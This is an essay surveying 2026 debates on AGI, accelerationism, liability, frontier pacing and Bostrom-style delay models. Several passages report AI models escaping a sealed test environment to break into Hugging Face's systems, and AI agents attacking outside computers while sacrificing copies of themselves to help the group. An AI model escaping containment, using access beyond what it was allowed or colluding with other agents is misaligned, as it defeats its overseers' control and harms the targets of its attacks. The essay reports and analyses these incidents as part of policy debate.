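$$S=\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to turn an idea into released software, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the process would be only 1.43 times as fast. Programmers could therefore produce far more code without their companies releasing much more software. The 30% figure is invented, though, and AI could speed up more of the process if it also helps with design and testing, or if new companies organise themselves around AI from the start.

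The economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits this view. In the spring, the journalist Derek Thompson found that American GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In November, the Mint column *Data-centre slowdown* described mainstream businesses as slow to adopt AI. The columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a funds transfer, even though OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming to solve 377 open questions in mathematics.

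These observations would also fit the early years of a much faster change. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubled every year, it would add only 0.8 points three years from now, but 3.2 points two years later. Companies are also trying to remove the bottlenecks. Mint reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers in businesses outside the technology industry. The record so far is good evidence against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it can't show that the change will take decades.

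### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of losing control with a different argument. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves a given task, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people let the system do. They think Dario Amodei confuses the two when he defines "powerful AI" partly by its ability to prove theorems and partly by its permission to order materials and direct experiments. A model that can design an experiment still can't run it unless somebody connects the model to a laboratory. They conclude that people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that companies have business reasons to do so, which regulators can reinforce.

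The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney report in *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had decided to give them that access. Riemer and Peter, whom The Week quotes, blame "a gross failure of security governance" and see no emerging superintelligence. They are probably right about the security, but less capable models would have been much less likely to find the way out. Capability can become power when containment is poor, so deciding to keep the two separate is not enough. The models also escaped during an internal evaluation, so business incentives against careless deployment would have offered little protection.

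There is no clear sign that the break-in changed Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In early September, *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays, included an August essay on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but none about Hugging Face. The list is weak evidence of what they think.

### The exception for automated AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. If AI systems could speed up AI research without limit, AI might have sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for this. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger. In his introduction to *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says he told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred. But his outline of the talk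 includes the heading "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement".

He and Kapoor doubt this for two reasons. Research has bottlenecks that AI may not remove, such as limited computing power, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Even if methods improved very quickly, the results would still spread through the economy at human speed.

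The first reason is a real objection to an intelligence explosion, and evidence on AI research will eventually settle how much it matters. The second is weaker, because AI could cause harm long before it changes productivity statistics. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption. An AI company that uses a new model internally can skip it too.

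Sam Altman said in July that the singularity had begun. Riemer and Peter reject such talk partly because models don't learn while in use. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, "learned nothing from what it did". That is true of the individual model, but recursive self-improvement works by having models help build their successors.

By November, some people thought this was close. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027. If Wang and Kokotajlo are right, Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that the label "AGI" was never the point, but governments would have a threshold to worry about, whatever it was called.

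### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he said it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or AlphaGo. Riemer and Peter similarly wrote that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". An essay in Persuasion goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty. It notes that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam may still be unable to practise law. If intelligence has no common scale, the arrival of AGI can't be defined as reaching a point on one.

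The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Pinker in an open letter in October 2026, arguing that mental abilities are distinct but correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a factor called g, and researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. For AI, he cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores.

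Pinker had already objected in 2022 that one can always extract such a factor from correlated scores. This is right, but the size of the factor still matters. With ten unrelated tests, the largest factor would explain only about 10% of the variance, so a factor that explains 80% is strong evidence that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. It doesn't show how models compare with people, because it describes differences among models. The pattern also isn't perfect, since Astra ranked below its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks.

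Alexander has a better argument that doesn't require a single scale. He cites a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans, since size has many dimensions and a snake can be long without being tall. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Similarly, a machine that beat people at every mental ability would be more intelligent than people no matter how one weighted the abilities. So the many dimensions of intelligence don't rule out superintelligence, but they do make it hard to rank current models against people. Alexander accepts that AI is still better at some things and worse at others.

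Alexander expects further progress to end this phase, and he has some evidence from the earlier debate. Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures, but GPT-4 then solved the problem easily. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because even a brilliant system would have to wait for the results of a drug trial, and that could slow progress however intelligence is measured.

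### Who gains from talk of AGI

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the promise of AGI mainly serves those who sell it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with a prediction that AGI would arrive "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow, illustrated with a photograph of Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announcing an investment in AI infrastructure. On this view, the promise can attract money and political support even if AGI never arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, since their valuations may rest partly on having promised it. These incentives are a good reason to distrust an announcement, but they don't show what a system can do.

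Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, is similarly suspicious of the word "normal". In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which argued that some AI can't work as advertised. She worries that "normal" makes the technology sound like inevitable progress, when people could refuse it. She also found it a strange word after weeks of hacks and outages. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is smaller than it sounds, because their distinction between capability and power also depends on people being free to decide what AI may do.

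### What evidence would count against each side

In their founding essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. A large rise in productivity across many industries within a few years would count against their view. So would companies handing over whole occupations to AI without first reorganising the work, or AI research getting faster with each generation of models.

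The opposite view would lose support if AI took over most AI research but models kept improving at the same rate as before. It would also lose support if very capable models were widely available for a decade and the economy still grew at its usual rate.

Mowshowitz warns against treating an uneventful 2027 as proof that the people who feared it were foolish. One such year wouldn't settle much. If one forecaster had given a radical transformation that year a 50% chance and another had given it 5%, an uneventful year would favour the second by 95 to 50, or slightly less than two to one.

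### Resilience instead of a race or a pause

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a "Manhattan Project for AGI" because nobody could tell when it had succeeded, and because greater capability wouldn't remove the obstacles to using AI productively. They also expect any lead to be short, since knowledge spreads quickly between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a gap they consider unimportant if AI's economic effects take decades. That argument would fail if AI research accelerated so much that a few months' lead became decisive.

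They are also wary of drastic restrictions. Thompson wants the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. In reply, they call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A general pause would have at least the first two. It would also be hard to enforce, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons possible to control. Governments might end up licensing models and deciding which research people could publish.

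Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report security flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids to defend against AI-assisted attacks. To prevent biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and would remain useful if a banned model leaked.

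Resilience, however, requires the kind of government work that Narayanan and Kapoor admit the United States does badly. Congress would have to fund it, and many agencies would have to cooperate. A small hospital may take years to replace vulnerable systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A few months' delay could therefore be quite valuable if defenders used it well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this to a limited extent, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

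## The case for advancing AI as fast as possible

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI but don't call for faster progress. Accelerationists do, but their arguments rest on very different premises, so an objection that defeats one often doesn't affect the others.

"Accelerationism" used to be a left-wing term. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined it, looks back in e-flux (2025) on a movement whose first manifesto appeared in 2013 and whose members hoped to use technology to move beyond capitalism. Most accelerationists today expect capitalism to produce the technology.

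### The appeal to physics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dates from May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, when an anonymous account called Beff Jezos launched it. Forbes later identified the author as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs a chip company, Extropic. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When an outside source keeps feeding energy to matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at capturing and using that energy.
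2. Living things do this well, and civilisations, markets and intelligent machines do it better still.
3. Physics therefore favours the growth of intelligence.
4. People should speed this growth up and distrust anyone who wants to steer it from the centre.

The first step draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who started from a standard result:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})}=e^{Q/kT}$$

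The left side compares the chance that a tiny system goes through a series of changes with the chance that it goes through them backwards. Q is the heat the system gives off during the changes, T is the temperature of its surroundings, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the changes are about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. England argued that matter which has absorbed and given off a lot of energy may therefore end up in arrangements that are hard to undo and look well adapted to their energy source.

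The equation has no term for intelligence. A forest fire also gives off a great deal of heat and is very hard to reverse. So the physics alone isn't enough to establish even the third step.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to promote it. Gravity pulls bricks towards the ground, but that is no reason to knock down houses. It is also odd to campaign for an outcome that physics supposedly favours anyway. Verdon could reply that societies which refuse to grow lose out to those that don't. That is more plausible, but it is an argument about competition, and what survives competition need not be good for people. The movement states in its founding principles that it has no particular loyalty to biological life, so by its own standard a future without humans could count as a success.

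This put off at least one early supporter. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI (not the Princeton computer scientist), had "e/acc" on his online profile for less than a year. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had wanted AI to arrive sooner and thought that was all the label meant. He dropped it after reading the philosopher Nick Land and finding fascists and an emphasis on post-humanism around the movement, though he still wants AI to arrive sooner.

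### Markets and liability

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) calls him e/acc's self-appointed, unofficial spokesman and says the movement's policy is to deregulate technology, especially AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology.

Andreessen's main argument is economic. He thinks free markets are a better way to find out what people want than central planning, and that the public gets most of the gains. For the second claim, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Andreessen also claims that slowing AI causes deaths.

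A company that keeps only 2% of the benefits it creates will invest too little, which supports Andreessen's argument. But companies may also bear only a small share of the harm they cause, which would lead them to take too many risks. The case for deregulation therefore depends on how much of that harm they have to pay for.

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, has an answer to that. He was Trump's AI czar until May 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. After Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", Sacks replied "go ahead" on September 13. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models are too dangerous. He thinks they would do so out of self-interest, according to his remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. A company whose product enables a damaging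 cyberattack faces "massive product-liability exposure", he said, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

Sacks opposes an approval process for AI models. In August, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were backing a new standards body, which supporters compared to the one that polices American stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that admires him, Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected a backlog of tests to delay models while China moved ahead.

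Liability has real advantages over such a queue. It needs no official who can predict which model is dangerous, and it leaves careful companies alone. But it gives a company the right incentive only up to the amount the company can pay. If a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp, then avoiding liability makes it worth at most

$$\Delta p\times\min(D,W)$$

to the company, where D is the damage and W is what the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and a disaster would cost $20 trillion. A precaution that makes the disaster one percentage point less likely is worth $200 billion to the world but no more than $20 billion to the company. The company would refuse to spend $50 billion on it, although that would be a bargain for everyone else. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but insurers can run out of money too. And after the worst disasters there might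 be no courts left to sue in.

So liability looks adequate for ordinary accidents and most hacks, but inadequate for catastrophes. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen a form of liability, with strict product-liability rules that apply from December 9, 2026. Strict liability means that an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European rules compensate individuals rather than businesses, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal claim.

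Sacks also suspects the motives of those who want regulation. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his warnings about a duopoly and a cartel. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces the theory behind this suspicion to the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and uses it to keep competitors out. Jensen Huang put it more crudely when he asked what better way there was to create demand than to create a problem. Huang has a motive of his own, since Nvidia sells the chips. The business analyst Ben Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call for pacing may be sincere, but adds that it would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

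That seems right, but a policy can benefit its advocates and still be a good idea. Sacks's "just do it" doesn't solve the problem either. Rodriguez (2026) replies in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. But Sam Altman partly agreed with Sacks, saying that companies don't need to wait for legislation to start making their models safer.

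### Washington's position

Trump's view is closer to Sacks's than to the companies'. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that on September 14 he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and claimed the industry already had enough regulation. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

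On September 29, Trump nevertheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It deals with how companies check themselves and does not limit the speed of development, which is probably why companies that had just asked for a slowdown could sign alongside Nvidia.

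Two weeks earlier, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) had challenged Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators at AI companies to bank regulators. Karpf argued that bank regulators get results only because the government can impose serious penalties. His argument applies to the accord too, because an auditor who finds a problem can report it, but the company decides what happens next.

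Some people who want the accelerationists to succeed are frustrated by this. In April, Anton Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* of the "regulatory nihilism" of recent months and warned that one "can't fight something with nothing". Liability and the accord partly answer this warning. But if a serious accident happens, voters may well want more than a voluntary promise, and accelerationists who have prepared no rules will have little influence over the ones Congress writes in a hurry.

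### Fear of concentrated power

Other opponents of controls worry less about delay than about who would control AI. Restricting the training of powerful models means giving someone the authority to decide who may train them. That authority would be extremely valuable if AI becomes as powerful as its critics fear, and whoever held it might never give it up. These opponents want to spread AI as widely as possible instead.

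Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, made the commercial version of this argument in September. According to The Indian Express, he asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set the rules for the world and called their plan to coordinate "a cartel by any other name".

A November opinion piece in Dossier makes the case on political grounds. It argues that Anthropic and the campaigners who want to stop AI development both want to take power from individuals. It points out that Anthropic's founders have reportedly kept a permanent 50.1% of the votes in the company. It also attacks a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research.

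The piece is polemical, but enforcing such a treaty would take a great deal of power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that a deliberate path for AI means letting some group of people choose it, and that there are reasons to worry about that.

This argument is weakest in assuming that AI will spread power if governments leave it alone. In September, before any such controls existed, Alberto Romero observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated progress at the frontier. Training a frontier model costs so much that few others can attempt it. Fear of concentrated power also isn't clearly a reason to go faster. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in September that a handful of entities must not control AI, and he also supported Amodei's outside evaluators.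 In November, several leading campaigners against superintelligence signed a statement accusing Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power".

The usual proposal for spreading power is open weights, or publishing a model's internal numbers so that anyone can run and modify it. This limits what a company can charge and its power to deny people access. But it doesn't give the public the means to train the next model, and nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

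Technology investors who want AI to advance quickly have disagreed about whether to publish the best models. In March 2024, Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if the comparison held, an ordinary company like OpenAI had far too little security to keep such a secret from China. Khosla wanted the models kept closed because he mainly feared a foreign rival, whereas Andreessen wanted them published because he mainly feared a domestic monopoly.

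### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with e/acc that technology has mostly been good for people and that central control is dangerous, but he disagrees with treating all progress alike. In a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", he proposed speeding up technology that makes it easier to defend than to attack, which he called d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. His examples include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that is provably free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Inner Cartography's *Fear & Loathing in the Acceleration Lane* (2026) lists a debate between him and Verdon in San Francisco on March 4, 2026.

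The reasoning is that a safer world can tolerate faster progress. If most buildings filter their air, a new virus does less damage, whoever made it, and governments have less reason to monitor every laboratory. Much of this resembles the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

The hardest part of defensive acceleration is telling defence from offence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both programmers trying to fix them and thieves trying to exploit them. Its effect depends on whether the fix comes before the attack. Suppose attackers learn to exploit a kind of flaw in June and hospitals finish patching it in December. Speeding up both by three months leaves the hospitals exposed for just as long. Defensive acceleration works only if defenders gain more time than attackers do, and that may require holding some tools back.

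Buterin seems to accept this. In a follow-up in January 2025, he proposed making users, deployers and developers liable for harm. In case liability proved insufficient, he also considered requiring AI chips to get regular authorisation from international bodies, which could then cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Few self-described accelerationists would agree to such a measure.

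### Whether catastrophe is possible at all

Buterin wants an emergency brake because he thinks AI could end very badly. Sacks treats that as a remote danger. He said in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry but that people were hyping it beyond the evidence. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that the risks were manageable.

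Prakash Narayanan goes much further. He told Shapira that the probability of doom by 2050 was "literally zero", although in the same conversation he gave a range that went up to 5%. He holds this view even though he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual person.

He has two main reasons. The first is that AI is a "multiplayer game", so competing systems and companies will stop any one of them from taking over. The second is that a self-improving AI still needs data centres, which take time and money to build. He compares an AI that escapes these limits to a perpetual motion machine.

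The point about data centres is a good argument against a takeover within a weekend, but many more could be built by 2050. The multiplayer argument depends on the players competing. According to The New Indian Express's account of METR's findings, some of the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in July sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. This shows that many AI agents can act as a single player, though not that rival companies' systems would cooperate, since these agents came from one company. Even if rival AI systems keep one another in check, humans could still lose out, much as a small country can suffer while great powers balance each other.

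A probability of exactly zero has a further problem, because by Bayes' theorem no evidence could ever raise it. Narayanan expects incidents far crazier than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet he says he completely rules out human extinction. His reply that most people and all economists agree with him doesn't help much, because most people have never tried to estimate the probability, and someone who does think about it can consider extinction very unlikely without considering it impossible.

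### Accepting a handover to AI

A few people want to advance AI quickly because they don't mind if AI systems eventually take charge. Richard Sutton gives the clearest argument. He said in 2025 that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed today's humans. He thinks people could regard such machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

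The argument shows at most that a handover is likely if nobody prevents it. Countries could agree to stop short of superintelligence, which would be difficult but not impossible without a world government. Parents who are proud of their children usually had some influence over how they turned out, and it is unclear how much influence anyone would have over how a superintelligence turns out.

By late 2026 critics called this attitude "handoverism", and people disagreed about who held it. Axios reported that executives at rival companies were rebuking a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei denied it entirely. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and compared the case for it to old arguments that dictators decide faster than parliaments.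 He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he is often happy to automate. He wants limits on using AI to build its own successors.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also disowned the idea of a handover to AI, which Dean Ball calls the "silent consensus". Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using trusted AI systems to monitor the rest. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon was more sympathetic to a handover, or at least more resigned to it. He wrote that opposing it in principle is easy, but that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organisations keep handing more of their operations to it.

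Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public statements, and the closest contrary evidence he could find was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation. So there is little basis for saying that Amodei secretly favours a handover. Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that the laboratories have no other plan for superintelligence. People could keep the formal right to decide while approving research and code they no longer understand. Barak himself expects the current path to end in a loss of control unless something caps the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set the cap. Anyone who shares that expectation and rejects a handover has a reason to slow AI development.

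Sacks opposes mandatory slowing, but he too rejects a handover. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying his "biggest worry" is a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to refuse human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein".

### An accelerationist case for pacing

The day after Amodei published his essay, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao responded with *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026). Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", sums up his position and adapts a military saying that soldiers who move carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes. Rao hadn't joined the safety movement, and four days later he published an essay whose subtitle said that effective altruism promises to solve AI safety, and "Now we have two problems."

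Whether going slower gets AI there faster depends on how likely and how costly a serious setback is. Suppose companies slow down by a fraction s for T years, and this makes an accident less likely by Δp. If the accident would halt development for H years, pacing saves time when

$$\Delta p\times H>s\times T$$

Slowing by 20% for five years loses one year of progress. If an accident would lead governments to halt development for four years, the slowdown is worth it only if it reduces the chance of the accident by more than 25 percentage points. That threshold is high, although a ten-year halt would lower it to 10 points. A safety failure has already delayed one company on a small scale. OpenAI paused training on its latest models for about two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

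An accelerationist who cares only about speed can therefore support pacing. If pacing led to the most growth in the long run, Verdon could hardly object on principle, since that is his aim. Someone who opposes pacing because it would concentrate power could still object, however much time it saved.

### Whether these arguments need AGI

Huang says AGI is here. Prakash Narayanan comes close, saying AI may already be smarter than any individual, but Sutton doubts that language models will reach AGI. Sacks writes of superintelligence as something companies could still agree not to build, which leaves open whether he thinks AGI has arrived.

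None of these arguments depends on whether AGI has arrived. Verdon's and Andreessen's arguments apply to nuclear power as much as to AI. Air filters stop viruses whether or not AGI exists. The fear of concentrated power gets stronger as AI improves, but it already applied to companies whose models nobody called AGI. Sutton's argument concerns machines well beyond AGI.

Accelerationists' expectations for the next few years matter more. Mowshowitz noticed that the opponents of a July letter that called for pacing want AI to go fast, but the progress they have in mind is moderate compared with what the letter's supporters fear, though very rapid by historical standards. If AI in 2030 is a much better version of today's software, courts and customers will have time to punish careless companies. They will have far less time if AI starts building its own successors next year, since a single product-liability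 case can take longer than that.

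## Weighing deaths during a delay against the risk of catastrophe

Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths is easy to put into numbers, and so is the opposing claim that a delay sacrifices little for the protection it gives. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe AGI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, and people who say "delay kills" focus on this number. People who favor a delay as insurance focus on the risk that AGI kills everyone. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

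### The break-even calculation

Suppose that only people now alive count, and that every death is equally bad. A delay then saves lives on average when

$$\Delta p > s\times d\times T$$

Here Δp is how much the delay lowers the chance of everyone dying, s is the share of deaths that AGI would prevent, d is the yearly death rate of 0.75%, and T is the length of the delay in years. If AGI would prevent every death, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, so a cut from 10% to 9% would be enough but a cut to 9.5% would not.

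The formula slightly overstates the harm of delay, because the people who die while waiting would also have faced the danger of the launch. If AGI would still have a 50% chance of killing everyone after the delay, it would have saved only half of these people on average, and the threshold falls to about 0.375 points. At risks below 10%, the correction is small.

The table changes one input at a time.

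| Assumption | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, AGI prevents every death and adds centuries to each life | 0.75 points |
| AGI prevents half of all deaths | 0.375 points |
| AGI prevents a tenth of all deaths | 0.075 points |
| The delay lasts five years | 3.75 points |
| AGI adds only ten years to each life | 0.15 points |

New treatments need trials and take years to reach patients, but that isn't a reason to assume a low share of preventable deaths. If cures arrive ten years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year also delays the cures by a year. The delay leads to fewer deaths only if AGI would never prevent some of them, or if ordinary medicine would have found the same cures by then.

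A five-year delay has to reduce the risk five times as much as a one-year delay to be justified, but it also allows five times as long for safety work. Whether to extend a delay therefore depends on how much risk each extra year removes, and that amount probably shrinks. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year removes two percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. After about nine years the risk is down to 7.5%, and another year would remove only 0.75 points, so the delay should end. If the risk started at 5%, even the first year would remove only half a point, so no delay would be worthwhile.

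The starting risk also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% couldn't justify waiting more than 16 months on this basis, even if waiting removed the risk entirely. At 10% the limit is about 13 years.

The number of years AGI would add to people's lives matters because a death during the delay may not take as many years as a death in a catastrophe. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and AGI would add ten. Someone who dies during the delay loses those ten years, while the average person killed in a catastrophe loses 50. The threshold is then a fifth of 0.75 points, or 0.15 points. If AGI added more years, the threshold would rise towards 0.75 but never pass it, because a catastrophe would take those added years too.

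### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a more detailed version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He argues that someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people who forgo superintelligence will keep dying at a rate of 170,000 a day.

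His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. The average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

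which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, however, and a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's second model therefore asks how long to wait if the risk falls by a constant fraction every year. The best delay is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

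where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
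| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon finished. It is often short when progress is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

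These results depend heavily on the death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year. He gets this by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. But most people die old, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the population a year. The actual death rate is the relevant one for a delay of a few years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to more than eleven years. This overstates the delay somewhat, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even a rate of 1% gives between eight and nine years. So the model favours speed much less than its published tables suggest.

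Bostrom then assumes that people care 3% less about each successive year of life. In the same case, with his original death rate, this raises the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life now count for little. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Adding a mild aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises the best delay to 1.1 years.

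The most important complication is that safety research may go faster once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three and a half months after AGI becomes available, 25% for the following year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the chance of extinction at launch to about 10%.

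If AGI were five years away instead and someone could speed it up, the best policy under the same assumptions would be to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When to pause therefore depends heavily on whether AGI has arrived. If Jensen Huang is right that it exists, the pause should happen now, but if it is still years away, the best policy in the model is often to hurry. However, Bostrom deliberately leaves AGI undefined, and he assumed the rates of safety progress rather than measuring them.

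The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is fair for the period before AGI arrives, when rushing is often the best choice in the model, but it leaves out the pause afterwards. Bostrom says that no particular policy follows from his analysis.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

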